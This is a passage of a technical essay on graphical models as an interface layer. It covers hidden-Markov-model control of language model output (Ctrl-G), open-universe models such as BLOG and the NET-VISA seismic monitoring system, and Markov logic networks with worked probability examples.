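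In protein design, graphical models come close to being a layer in Domingos's sense. Biologists already use the same pairwise form, which they call a Potts model, to describe how positions in a protein evolve together, and the physics-based design programs Rosetta and Osprey use it for their energy functions. Defresne and colleagues can therefore add their learned tables to any of these and use an exact solver on the total for a small problem, or an approximate one for a large protein. Neither the network nor the solver depends on where the other numbers came from. However, this layer serves only one field and has a fixed set of variables and one kind of factor.

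### Steering a language model word by word

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about the finished text. Suppose a sentence must end with "in the park". To choose the next word properly, the model would need the probability that the text will end that way after each possible choice. That means adding up the probabilities of all continuations that end with the phrase. There are exponentially many, and a neural language model has no efficient way to compute this sum.

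*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) uses a hidden Markov model as the layer between a language model and a constraint on its output. The system, Ctrl-G, trains the hidden Markov model to imitate the language model, using text the language model has generated. For each candidate word, Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for the word by the hidden Markov model's estimate of the chance that the text will go on to meet the constraint.

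Say the text so far is "A man is walking", and the language model gives probabilities of 0.5 to "home", 0.3 to "quickly" and 0.2 to "in". If the estimated chances of ending with "in the park" are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3, the products are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06. Dividing by their total gives new probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so "in" moves from last place to first. (These numbers are invented.)

Ctrl-G represents the constraint as a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the text word by word and tracks its progress. An automaton for "the phrase *gets cold* must appear" has three states: nothing yet, "gets" has just appeared, and the phrase is complete. Ctrl-G runs the same kind of calculation as the neighbour watching H1's windows, but backwards from the end of the text and over pairs of states, one from the hidden Markov model and one from the automaton. A word that makes the constraint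 impossible to satisfy gets a probability of exactly zero. The text therefore satisfies the constraint even if the hidden Markov model imitates the language model poorly, though a poor imitation makes the text clumsier.

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on 800 story passages where a model had to continue the text or fill a gap, often with required phrases, a required length or both. They applied it to a language model with 7 billion parameters and compared the results with GPT-4's. Ctrl-G met the constraints every time, while GPT-4 met them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. Human judges, who didn't know the constraints, rated GPT-4's continuations as better written (4.40 against 4.08 out of 5) but Ctrl-G's insertions as slightly better (3.67 against 3.44). GPT-4 is several generations old, so the gap doesn't show how often current models break such constraints. Ctrl-G's perfect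 score comes from the method and would hold for any language model.

The hidden Markov model was large, with 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters, more than a quarter of the size of the language model it steered. The computation per word also grows with the square of the number of hidden states. *Norm-Q* (2025) therefore explores ways to compress the hidden Markov model. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) uses a neural network to adapt the hidden Markov model to the text at hand, but updating it at every word makes the running time grow with the square of the text's length.

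Ctrl-G's predecessor, presented in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023), handled only required keywords, but like Ctrl-G, it needed no retraining when the keywords changed. Other researchers have since extended the range of constraints. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses hidden Markov models to control attributes of a text, and *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) uses a hidden Markov model to control the output format while the language model handles the task.

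The deterministic automata that Ctrl-G uses can need exponentially many states for some patterns. In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) use nondeterministic automata, which can be more compact but may accept the same sentence by several routes. Adding up the routes would count some sentences more than once, so their method counts only one route per sentence and estimates the total from random samples. The result is approximate, whereas Ctrl-G's calculation is exact, but they prove a bound on the error under mild assumptions.

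### What lasted and what the networks absorbed

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish between encouraging a model to comply with a rule and enforcing the rule. This distinction explains much of the history of graphical models as the layer. Encouragement was enough for labelling pixels, because neighbouring pixels usually share a label but don't have to, and at the edge of an object they shouldn't. With plenty of labelled photographs, a network could learn this preference without a graphical model. A limit of five types of amino acid in a protein has to be enforced, because a protein with six doesn't meet it.

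*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026), by contrast, applies Ctrl-G during training, to make a language model try out phrases such as "look for a pattern" or "try another way" while it works on mathematics problems. Training then rewards the attempts that succeed, and the model learns to use such phrases on its own. Their use doesn't have to be guaranteed, so the hidden Markov model can be removed when training ends.

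However, enforcing strict rules doesn't in itself require a graphical model. The common way to make a language model produce valid JSON, a standard data format, is to block each token that would immediately break the format. This uses no probabilities other than the language model's own. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that popular open-source tools work this way, as does OpenAI's programming interface, as far as they know. The method can fail, because a model may keep opening brackets, each of which is allowed, until it reaches its length limit without closing any of them.

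Dang and colleagues fix this by blocking every token from which the text can no longer be completed within the limit. This also requires only an automaton. The hidden Markov model estimates which permitted continuations are likely. Without it, a program that must end a sentence with "in the park" may write something unrelated and tack the phrase on, as in Zhang and colleagues' example, "an heavily secured.in the park". The case for graphical models is therefore strongest when the output must satisfy a rule and its quality also matters, since logic takes less computation when only the rule matters.

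Scarce data also favors graphical models. The learned Sudoku model could learn from a hundred puzzles because it only had to find a compact set of rules. But this advantage may shrink if data becomes plentiful or networks improve. Graphical models have a more secure advantage when users introduce constraints after training and change them from one request to the next, because the training data cannot contain those constraints.

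The guarantees also cover only what the rules specify. An automaton can ensure that a sentence contains "in the park" but cannot check whether the sentence is true. Marra and colleagues point out that a model can provably satisfy a formal specification and still not do what its user intended. This problem affects the systems described here less than most, because their tasks came with ready-made symbols, namely digits, amino acids and words. Nobody has a comparable list of symbols for everything that a vector of 1,000 numbers may represent about a street.

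## The limit of a fixed set of variables

A Sudoku puzzle always has 81 cells, and a protein designer knows the length of the chain before the solver starts. Streets are less convenient. Builders add houses, and a photograph may show only some of them. Domingos complained that graphical models can only describe propositional universes, in which somebody has listed all the variables in advance. This complaint could mean any of three things:

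- Impossibility: no graphical model can represent certain distributions over objects and their relations.
- Length: a graphical model can represent them, but it is too long for anyone to write or learn.
- Reuse: a model of one set of objects is no help with another set.

### Impossible or just long?

The impossibility claim is false if the objects are finite and listed. For example, grounding the weighted rule "an alarm usually means a burglary" for a street of 1,000 houses gives 1,000 copies of the rule over 2,000 true-or-false variables, which is an ordinary network. Quantifiers can be grounded too, since "every house has an alarm" becomes a long "and", and "some house has an alarm" becomes a long "or". A graphical model can represent any distribution over a finite list of ground atoms, if necessary with a single enormous factor that covers all of them.

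Length is a more serious problem. *Unifying Logic and Probability* puts the rules of chess at about one page in first-order logic, 100,000 pages in propositional logic and 10³⁸ pages as a finite automaton. A first-order rule can use a relation such as On(p, c, x, y, t), which means that a piece of type p and colour c is on square (x, y) at move t. One rule about rooks then covers every rook, square and move. Propositional logic needs a separate variable for every combination of piece, square and move, such as "white rook on a1 at move 1". With 12 kinds of piece, 64 squares and 100 moves, that makes 76,800 variables. The automaton is longer still because it needs a separate state for every arrangement of the board.

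Russell estimates that the rules of chess would take 100,000 pages to write in propositional logic. That makes them long rather than impossible to express, though he writes that they are beyond Bayesian networks. At 3,000 characters a page, they would take up 300 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. The hard part is writing those pages or getting a program to learn them.

A separate variable for each house makes learning harder, because each variable normally has its own probabilities to estimate. Suppose that each of the 1,000 houses has a burglary on any given night with probability 0.003, and that the police have records for 100 nights. About 74% of the houses will have no burglaries in that time, so a program that estimates each house's risk from its own record will put the risk for those houses at zero. If one rule covers all the houses, the program can pool 100,000 house-nights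 containing about 300 burglaries, and its estimate will typically be within about 6% of the true probability.

The 1,000-house network has no variables for house number 1,001. Someone has to add them, connect them and fill in their tables, and they have to do all of this again to build a network for another town.

### Templates for a known list of objects

Russell extends the burglar alarm to several geological regions, each of which can have its own earthquake. The probabilities differ from those in Holmes's example, but the structure is the same. For every house h and every region r:

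- P(Burglary(h)) = 0.003
- P(Earthquake(r)) = 0.002
- Alarm(h) depends on Burglary(h) and on Earthquake(FaultRegion(h)), where FaultRegion(h) is the region that contains the house. The alarm rings with probability 0.9 if both are true, 0.8 for a burglary alone, 0.4 for an earthquake alone and 0.01 for neither.

With two houses in region A and three in region B, these statements produce a Bayesian network with two earthquake variables, five burglary variables and five alarm variables. Its tables contain 27 numbers, but someone had to choose only six values to fill them. For 1,000 houses in ten regions, the same six values fill tables containing 5,010 numbers.

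Houses in the same region are linked because an earthquake there affects all of them. If one alarm in region B rings and Holmes knows nothing about the others, the probability of a burglary at that house is 0.18. If a second alarm in the region is also ringing, the probability falls to 0.07, and if all three are ringing it falls to 0.009, because a single earthquake would explain them all. An alarm in region A does not change the probability. A model that treated each house separately would give 0.18 in every case.

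Researchers first built such networks with ordinary programs that looped over the regions and, within each region, over the houses. Plates show the same repetition in a drawing, with a box around the repeated part of the graph and a label giving the number of copies. BUGS and Infer.NET also let users describe repeated structure without naming every variable. Russell observes that in all of these tools a fixed program builds the network, so every possible world has the same variables with the same connections. No one treated the program as something that a learning algorithm could write.

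Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer's probabilistic relational models, along with several similar languages, replaced the program with general statements like those about alarms. The user adds a relational skeleton, which lists the objects of each type and the relations between them, such as which house is in which region. The statements and the skeleton together determine one ordinary Bayesian network.

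A model built from a Bayesian network determines exactly one probability distribution, provided that the arrows don't form a cycle. This is an advantage over earlier work, which attached probabilities directly to logical sentences. Suppose a user states only that a burglary at H1 has probability 0.003 and that an alarm there has probability 0.013. The probability of both could then be anything from 0 to 0.003, so the user can't work out how informative the alarm is. Adding more statements may narrow the range, but it may also produce a contradiction.

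Templates therefore deal with the length problem and much of the reuse problem, since a new town needs a new skeleton but no new rules. The six numbers may be wrong for that town, though, and somebody still has to supply a complete and correct list of houses.

### Closed and open universes

Suppose a computer stores the facts that William's father is Bill and that Junior's father is Bill. These facts are compatible with Bill having any number of children from one upwards, although a database would count two, because "Junior" may be William's nickname and Bill may have other children whom nobody has mentioned.

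The database's answer depends on two assumptions: different names always refer to different objects (unique names), and every object has a name (domain closure). Russell calls a language that makes both assumptions closed-universe, and gives SQL and logic programs as examples. Full first-order logic makes neither assumption, so it is an open-universe language. With two names and one relation between pairs of objects, a closed universe has four pairs and therefore 16 possible worlds, while an open universe has infinitely many possible worlds.

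An open-universe probability model assigns probabilities to worlds that may differ in which objects they contain and in what each name refers to. This matters for perception because the input seldom comes with a list of the objects present. On radar, for example, some blips are noise, and an aircraft may produce no blip.

Suppose an area contains one aircraft, with probability 0.1, or none. On each radar sweep, an aircraft produces a blip with probability 0.9, and noise independently produces one with probability 0.05. After one sweep with a single blip, the probability that an aircraft is present is 0.66, and after a second such sweep it is 0.97. The observer has inferred that an object exists by attributing two blips to it, and can now name it and apply rules to it.

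Sometimes an object leaves no direct trace at all. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified Neptune as a planet. Russell notes that a tracking model can support the same kind of inference if it lets objects influence one another's paths.

Neural networks solve part of this problem. An object detector proposes objects in a photograph by returning a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. But two photographs of the same street produce two lists, and the system still has to determine which boxes show the same house, whether a low-scoring box shows a house at all, and whether a house missing from the second list was hidden behind a lorry. A layer that accepts only a fixed list of objects leaves these decisions to code outside the layer, which usually has to pick one answer. This is the early rounding Domingos warned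 about, applied to objects instead of to facts about them.

### An unknown number of houses

Brian Milch, Russell and colleagues introduced BLOG (short for Bayesian logic), a language for open-universe models, in 2005. It adds number statements to the kind of template used for the alarms. In Russell's small example, these statements specify that there are one, two or three regions, and that each region has zero to four houses, with every number in each range equally likely.

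A program can generate a possible world from this model one step at a time. It might draw two regions (probability 1/3), no earthquake in either (0.998 each) and one house in each region (0.2 each). Then it might draw a burglary at the second house (0.003) but not at the first (0.997). These probabilities multiply to about 0.00004. If the alarm then rings at the second house (0.8) and stays silent at the first (0.99), the complete world has a probability of about 0.00003.

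This tiny model has 317,680,374 worlds with nonzero probability. A region has two possibilities for its earthquake and four for each house (burglary or not, alarm or not). Each region has zero to four houses, so it can be in 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682 states. There can be one, two or three regions, so the total number of worlds is 682 + 682² + 682³.

Every object in BLOG carries a record of its origin, such as "the third house in the second region". Because of these records, the program can reach each world by only one sequence of draws, so the probability of a world is a single product. Without them, it would be a sum over every sequence that leads to that world. As with a Bayesian network, every well-formed BLOG model defines exactly one distribution.

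An ordinary network could imitate this example. Since there are at most three regions and 12 houses, a programmer could include variables for all of them, plus a variable for whether each one exists. That makes only 42 variables. The impossibility claim is therefore true only when the number of objects has no maximum. For example, a BLOG model can draw the number of regions from a Poisson distribution, which gives every whole number some probability. No finite network can represent that distribution exactly, although one with a high enough maximum can approximate it as closely as needed.

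Uncertainty about identity is harder to represent with a fixed set of variables. Ten mentions of a house in police reports might refer to one house, ten different houses or any number in between, and there are 115,975 ways to group them. For 20 mentions, there are about 52 trillion. A flat network can represent this with a variable for each pair of mentions, true if they refer to the same house. It then needs a constraint on every set of three mentions, because if the first matches the second and the second matches the third, the first must match the third. For 1,000 mentions, the network needs 499,500 variables and more than 166 million constraints.

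BLOG's general inference method avoids building such a network. It starts with one world that fits the evidence and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as moving a burglary, adding a house or deciding that two names refer to the same person. It accepts or rejects each change at random, with odds set so that in the long run it visits worlds in proportion to their probability. It estimates the probability of a burglary as the fraction of its visits that are to worlds containing one. A world may be infinite, as when an aircraft has a position at every future moment, so the program fills in only the variables relevant to the evidence and the question. Under standard conditions, this method converges to the correct answer for any well-formed model, but it can take a very long time.

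### Which citations refer to the same book?

In 2002 CiteSeer, a search engine for scientific papers, listed more than 120 distinct books by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who had written one well-known textbook together. People had cited the textbook with different abbreviations, misspellings and punctuation, and CiteSeer had counted many of the variants as separate books.

An open-universe model treats the citations as evidence about researchers and papers that nobody has listed. In Russell's simplified version, the number of researchers is around 1,000 but could easily be ten times higher or lower. One researcher in five is a professor, and professors typically write about 30 papers, while others write about ten. The model generates each citation by picking a paper at random and combining its title with its author's name, with occasional mistakes. Given the text of the citations, the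 program infers which papers probably produced them.

Hanna Pasula, Russell and colleagues tested a version that allows several authors per paper. Russell reports that on four standard collections of citations, it made only a third to a half as many errors as CiteSeer, without being told which citations matched. Part of the improvement came from dividing citations into names and titles while also working out which ones refer to the same paper. A program can use other citations of the same paper to decide where an author's name ends and the title begins, but it needs to know the title to find those citations. Most systems do one job first and carry its mistakes into the other. In the joint model, all the citations of a paper have to agree on its title and authors, so each additional citation makes the others easier to read.

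This result is from 2003, and CiteSeer is now a weak baseline. The comparison is evidence that reasoning about identity can outperform a fixed matching procedure, but it is not evidence that an open-universe model would outperform current neural networks at the same task.

### Detecting nuclear tests

The most important application of open-universe models is verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna responsible for this, runs a worldwide network of sensors that will have 321 stations when complete. Software has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same earthquake or explosion, and analysts then review the resulting list of events. Nobody knows beforehand how many events there were, and about 90% of the detections that reach the software are false alarms.

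NET-VISA, which Nimar Arora, Russell and Erik Sudderth developed, treats the events as unknown objects. Its model begins with a random number of events, each with a time, place, depth and magnitude. The model assumes that natural events tend to occur where earthquakes have occurred before, and that man-made ones happen at the surface and are equally likely anywhere on Earth. Each event may then produce a detection at each station for each type of seismic wave, with a probability that depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance from the station. Noise also produces detections. Given the detections, the program searches for the most probable set of events. A station that detected nothing also provides evidence, since a large explosion nearby should have registered there. Conventional methods locate an event using only the stations that detected it.

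The 2009 comparison that Russell reports included 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4. NET-VISA missed 11.1% of them and the CTBTO's automated bulletin missed 27.4%, a difference of about 4,400 events. In some regions with dense local networks, which provide an independent check, NET-VISA found up to 50% more real events than the CTBTO's analysts listed in their final bulletins. Its location estimate for North Korea's February 2013 nuclear test was 0.75 kilometres from the tunnel entrance.

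A program can always miss fewer events by reporting more of them, so it matters how analysts judged the extra ones. Since January 2018, they have used NET-VISA's list to look for events that the older software missed. Over the next three years or so, NET-VISA proposed about 14% more events than the older software. The number of events in the analysts' bulletin rose by 4.6%, or about seven a day, compared with earlier years. This suggests that many of the extra events were real, though other changes may have contributed to the rise. NET-VISA did slightly worse on events more than 300 kilometres down, probably because it assumes that natural events are equally common at all depths. In Russell's version of the model, that assumption is a single line.

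Replacing the older software has taken much longer. Russell wrote in 2015 that the CTBTO intended to deploy NET-VISA as soon as possible. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Working Group B, in which the treaty's signatories discuss verification, did not approve NET-VISA's bulletin as the analysts' new starting point until 2025. By the end of that year, the organisation had not announced that the switch was complete. The approved version was trained on a longer record of past data. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, 2025) presents a test in which training on ten years of data instead of three months raised the overlap with the analysts' bulletin from 0.770 to 0.780.

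NET-VISA is strong evidence that open-universe models are useful, but weaker evidence that they can be an interface layer. Russell can write the model in about 20 lines of BLOG, but the working system doesn't use BLOG's general inference method. It uses an algorithm that its developers designed for this one problem and that Shashkin describes as heuristic. Russell concedes that general inference for BLOG and similar languages "remains too slow" and that most real applications need some specially designed component. Compiling a model into dedicated code has made BLOG more than 100 times faster in experiments, but such components are still needed. With a true interface layer, a seismologist could write the 20 lines and leave inference to existing software, as many statisticians do with Stan.

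### The case for flat models

Many applications don't need an open-universe model. A hospital's diagnostic model can use the same list of symptoms and diseases for every patient. In DeepLab, the random field had one variable per pixel, and the number of pixels was known. When the number of variables changes between problems, a short program can build a new network each time, as EffieDes does for each new protein shape. Flat models also work with mature, fast solvers such as toulbar2, whereas an open-universe model may require its user to design a new algorithm.

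Relations can also be flattened into the columns of a table. To predict burglaries, an analyst could make a spreadsheet with one row per house and a column for the share of other alarms in the region that are ringing. A standard classifier could learn from this that a lone alarm is stronger evidence of a burglary than one of many. If the analyst only wants to predict burglaries, this model may be enough.

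Domingos knew that people worked this way. He replied that a good interface layer should spare them this manual work, because it takes a lot of effort and the results are brittle and hard to reuse. The effort is now the least convincing of these complaints, since programs that build networks are often short and language models can write many of them.

A better reason is that the spreadsheet is brittle. Suppose the analyst learns that a faulty alarm at one house can set off the alarm next door. The analyst can add this to a relational model with one more statement about neighbouring houses. The spreadsheet doesn't record which houses are neighbours, so the analyst has to go back to the original data, create new columns and retrain the classifier. The classifier also answers only one question, like a network trained only to predict burglaries, so anyone who wants the probability of an earthquake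 needs another spreadsheet, with one row per region.

The argument from reuse is stronger still, and it applies even to programs that build a new network for each problem. Such a program already contains a template, since it applies the same rule to every house or every pair of amino acids. But each team writes its template in its own code, and the solver receives only the finished network. For 1,000 houses in ten regions, the solver receives 5,010 numbers with no indication that they came from six. It could save time by treating identical houses alike, but it would first have to work out which ones are identical. A learning algorithm can't revise the rule about earthquakes either, because the rule isn't included in the network.

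## Markov logic: weighted first-order formulas

Markov logic keeps rules in the model as first-order formulas. The user writes the formulas, attaches a numerical weight to each and supplies a list of objects. Software can then build a network for any such list, and a learning algorithm can revise the weights or the formulas.

Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov Logic Networks*, define a Markov logic network as a set of pairs (Fᵢ, wᵢ), in which Fᵢ is a first-order formula and wᵢ is a real number. Together with a finite set of constants, which name the objects, these pairs determine an ordinary Markov network. It contains:

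- one true-or-false variable for each ground atom, such as Alarm(H1);
- one feature for each grounding of each formula, with the formula's weight.

All the groundings of a formula share one weight, so the program only has to count how many of them are true:

P(x) = (1/Z) × exp(w₁n₁(x) + w₂n₂(x) + …)

Here nᵢ(x) is the number of true groundings of formula i in world x. On the street of 1,000 houses where a lorry sets off the alarm at number 417, the rule "if the alarm rings, there is a burglary" has 999 true groundings. As a first-order axiom, the rule would make this world impossible, but with weight w in Markov logic it makes the world eʷ times less probable than one that also satisfies the rule at number 417, other things being equal.

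### One rule and one house

Richardson and Domingos illustrate the definition with a single formula, R(x) ⇒ S(x), and a single object. Let R stand for an alarm and S for a burglary. There are four possible worlds, and the formula is false only in the one where the alarm rings without a burglary:

| Alarm | Burglary | True groundings | Score | Probability if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 | eʷ | 0.32 |
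| no | yes | 1 | eʷ | 0.32 |
| yes | no | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| yes | yes | 1 | eʷ | 0.32 |

The scores add up to Z = 3eʷ + 1. Once the alarm rings, only the last two worlds remain, so

P(S | R) = eʷ / (eʷ + 1) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ)

This is 0.5 at w = 0, 0.88 at w = 2 and 0.993 at w = 5. It tends to 1 as w grows, which is the answer logic gives.

The table also gives burglary an oddly high probability of 0.64 before anyone hears an alarm, because the only world that the rule makes less likely is one without a burglary. Nothing in the model reflects how rare burglaries are. Richardson and Domingos therefore recommend adding each relation as a separate formula, so that Burglary(x) gets a weight that roughly captures how common burglaries are.

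The weights then interact. A weight of −4.6 on Burglary(x) would on its own make the probability of a burglary 0.01, and adding the same rule at w = 2 raises it to only 0.07 after an alarm. This is easy to get wrong when setting weights by hand. Richardson and Domingos suggest writing down how often each formula should be true and letting the learning algorithm find weights that match.

### Anna, Bob and their friends

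The standard example of Markov logic has two formulas about smoking:

- Smokes(x) ⇒ Cancer(x), with weight 1.5
- Friends(x, y) ⇒ (Smokes(x) ⇔ Smokes(y)), with weight 1.1

The symbol ⇔ means "if and only if", so the second formula means that friends either both smoke or both don't. Both formulas are false as universal statements, since some smokers never get cancer and some smokers have friends who don't smoke.

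With two people, Anna and Bob, there are eight ground atoms and so 256 possible worlds. Two atoms are for smoking, two for cancer and four for friendship, because friendship can be one-sided and the formula also covers friendship with oneself. The first formula has two groundings and the second has four, but the two about self-friendship are always true, so they don't affect the probabilities. Two atoms are linked in the graph if they appear in the same grounding, so Smokes(Anna), Smokes(Bob) and Friends(Anna, Bob) form a triangle, and Cancer(Anna) connects only to Smokes(Anna).

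Suppose Anna smokes, and she and Bob each consider the other a friend. The probability that Bob smokes comes from comparing two totals:

- If he smokes, both friendship groundings are true, which contributes e²·² = 9.03. The cancer rule contributes e¹·⁵ = 4.48 if he has cancer and 1 if he doesn't, or 5.48 in all. The product is 49.5.
- If he doesn't smoke, both friendship groundings are false and contribute 1. The cancer rule is true whether or not he has cancer, so it contributes 2 × 4.48 = 8.96.

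All other terms are the same in both cases and cancel. Bob smokes with probability 49.5 / (49.5 + 8.96), or about 0.85. If he and Anna were not friends, it would be 0.38. Being friends with a smoker also raises his probability of cancer from 0.62 to 0.77, although no formula connects friendship to cancer directly. (Both figures are far too high, again because the model lacks a formula for how common cancer is.)

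We can also use the network to infer friendship from smoking habits. If we know only that Anna smokes and Bob doesn't, the probability that Anna considers Bob a friend is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both smoke or neither does.

With 100 people, the same two formulas produce 10,200 ground atoms and 10,100 groundings, but still only two weights to learn. However, the same weights can give different probabilities when the number of people changes.

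### What Markov logic adds to each side

The relational templates for Bayesian networks could already cover any number of houses with a few statements, but their arrows must not form a cycle. This makes it awkward to model friends' influence on each other, where Anna's smoking depends on Bob's and Bob's on Anna's. Markov logic has no arrows, so the user can write rules with such mutual dependencies and doesn't need to give a full table of probabilities for every relation.

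Richardson and Domingos prove that Markov logic can represent any probability distribution over a finite set of discrete variables, so it can represent everything a propositional model can. A Bayesian network translates into one formula for each entry in its conditional probability tables, weighted by the logarithm of that entry's probability. For Holmes's alarm, one formula with weight ln 0.94 is Burglary(h) ∧ ¬Earthquake ∧ Alarm(h), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Twelve such formulas describe a street of any length on which all the houses share one earthquake variable.

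The main gain over logic is that an exception to a formula makes a world less probable rather than impossible. In Markov logic, each further exception to the same formula lowers the world's probability by the same factor. Richardson and Domingos describe an earlier proposal, made by Mark Paskin in 2002, that instead attached a probability to each whole formula, so a world with one cancer-free smoker was as unlikely as a world full of them.

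First-order logic is a limiting case of Markov logic. If the formulas are consistent and all have the same weight, then as that weight tends to infinity, the worlds that satisfy all the formulas become equally probable and the probability of every other world tends to 0. In this limit, a statement follows logically from the formulas exactly when its probability is 1.

Markov logic can also use formulas that contradict one another. Say one security firm contributes the rule that an alarm means a burglary, with weight 2, and another contributes the rule that an alarm means no burglary, with weight 1. When an alarm rings, no world satisfies both rules, so a logical program could prove anything. In Markov logic, the probability of a burglary depends on the difference between the two weights, and is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73.

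Richardson and Domingos therefore suggest merging knowledge bases (collections of formulas) that different people have written, even if they partly disagree. After merging, someone has to relearn the weights on data, because the weights of duplicate rules add up. If both firms contribute the first rule with weight 2, its total weight becomes 4 and the probability of a burglary rises from 0.88 to 0.98, even if both firms copied the rule from the same manual.

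The best argument for Markov logic as an interface layer may be that it can express many separate tasks in the same way. Sorting web pages by topic is a query about a relation between pages and topics, predicting who will work with whom is a query about a relation between people, and matching duplicate records is a query about whether two names refer to the same thing. Researchers had developed specialised methods for each task, but in Markov logic each takes a few formulas and uses the same inference software.

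### Three assumptions about objects

Richardson and Domingos normally assume a closed universe, with unique names and domain closure. They also assume known functions, meaning the program is given the value of every function in advance. For example, it must be given the region that FaultRegion(H1) refers to, so that it can replace the term with the region's name. These three assumptions ensure that the number of worlds is finite.

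Richardson and Domingos show how to drop all three assumptions as long as the domain is finite. To drop unique names, the user adds a relation Equals(x, y) and formulas stating that equality is symmetric and transitive and that equal objects have the same properties. If the number of unknown objects is uncertain but has a maximum, the program can build a network for each possible number and average the answers, weighted by the probability of each number. Each possible value of an uncertain function gets its own ground atom, such as "FaultRegion(H1) is region A".

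Parag and Domingos tried the first of these methods in 2004 on Cora, a collection of citations to computer science papers. Suppose two citations clearly refer to the same paper, but one gives the conference as "ICML" and the other as "MLC". The model can infer that these are the same conference, which then helps it match other pairs of citations. This worked better than deciding each pair separately.

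The user writes transitivity in one line, but the computer still has to handle as many constraints as in a flat network.

### Learning the weights

To learn weights, the program needs a database of true ground atoms, and it normally assumes that any atom missing from the database is false. It then looks for the weights that make the database most probable. For each weight, the slope of the log-probability is a simple difference:

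slope for wᵢ = nᵢ(data) − E[nᵢ]

The first term is the number of true groundings of formula i in the data, and the second is the number expected under the current weights. If a formula is true more often than the model predicts, its weight should rise.

Suppose there are records for 100 houses, and the rule "if the alarm rings, there is a burglary" is true at 90 of them. With a weight of zero, all four worlds in the earlier table are equally probable, so the expected number of houses where the rule is true is 75. The slope of the log-probability is 90 − 75 = 15, so the weight goes up. At w = ln 3, about 1.10, the rule is true at each house with probability 3eʷ / (3eʷ + 1) = 9/10. The expected number is then 90, so the slope is zero and learning stops. The log-probability has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck.

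Here the houses are independent, so the expected number is easy to calculate. In general, it is a sum over every possible database. Richardson and Domingos first estimated it by random sampling on a database about their own department. After 24 hours, the sampler had not converged even for the first set of weights, and they estimated that training would take between 20 and 400 days.

They turned instead to pseudo-likelihood, which the statistician Julian Besag had introduced in 1975. It replaces the probability of the whole database with a product of smaller probabilities, one for each ground atom given the values of its neighbours:

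P*(x) = P(x₁ | neighbours of x₁) × P(x₂ | neighbours of x₂) × …

In a database where Anna and Bob are friends, both smoke and Anna has cancer, the program calculates the probability of Smokes(Anna) by comparing this world with one that differs only in that Anna doesn't smoke. The cancer rule is true for her in both worlds, but the two friendship groundings are false in the second, so her smoking has probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²·²), or 0.90. The partition function is the same for both worlds and cancels out. With this method, training on the department's data took about 16 minutes.

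The drawback is that the program learns to predict each atom from neighbours whose values may be unknown in use, a problem Defresne and colleagues also met with Sudoku. If the user knows which relations people will ask about, the program can instead learn to predict only those relations from the rest, though training then requires inference again.

Programs can also learn the formulas. A typical search starts with single atoms and extends them one relation at a time, requiring each new relation to share a variable with the formula so far. It might extend "x doesn't smoke" to "x doesn't smoke or x has cancer", which is equivalent to the first rule about Anna and Bob. The program fits weights for the candidates, keeps those that most improve the pseudo-likelihood, and repeats. Richardson and Domingos instead used an existing program, CLAUDIEN, in their own experiments. It searches for logical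 rules without evaluating them as parts of a probability model.

### Who advises whom?

Richardson and Domingos tested Markov logic on their own department, computer science at the University of Washington, using data from its website and a bibliography database. The data covered 2,707 objects, including people, courses and publications, with relations such as AuthorOf and TaughtBy. Of 4,106,841 possible ground atoms, 3,380 were true.

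Four members of the department, who hadn't seen the data, wrote rules about university life. Merging these rules produced 96 formulas, such as "each student has at most one advisor" and "if a student is an author of a paper, so is her advisor". Many of the formulas had exceptions, and the collection was inconsistent.

The task was to work out who advised whom. The researchers divided the data into five research areas and tested on each in turn after training on the other four. In the easier version, they gave the program every relation except advising. In the harder version, they also withheld who was a student and who was a professor.

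One baseline used only logic. Since no world satisfied all the rules, the researchers took the worlds that satisfied as many groundings as possible and scored each pair of people by the fraction of those worlds in which one advised the other. Two other baselines, a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each clue as independent evidence, and a learned Bayesian network, used only probability. Both models need a table with fixed columns, so the researchers designed up to 148 columns, such as the number of papers two people had written together.

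Each method ranked all pairs of people by probability. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve. The area is larger when fewer false pairs rank above true ones, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method | Other relations known | Students and professors unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Markov logic, volunteers' rules | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| Markov logic, volunteers' and CLAUDIEN's rules | 0.152 | 0.203 |
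| Markov logic, CLAUDIEN's rules only | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Logic only, volunteers' rules | 0.059 | 0.048 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Bayesian network | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The score of 0.215 is more than ten times what a random ranking would get. The test areas contained 17,309 pairs drawn from 283 people, so even if everyone had an advisor, a random ranking would score less than 0.02. The records also limited the score, because they were incomplete and contained too little information to identify most of the advisors. Some of the highest-ranked errors paired students with former advisors with whom they had written many papers.

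The most informative comparison is between the first and fourth rows, where the methods differ only in their weights. The logical baseline is equivalent to Markov logic with all weights equal and infinite, and learning the weights raised the score from 0.059 to 0.215. Markov logic also did no worse when it had to infer who was a student, whereas logic and naive Bayes scored lower.

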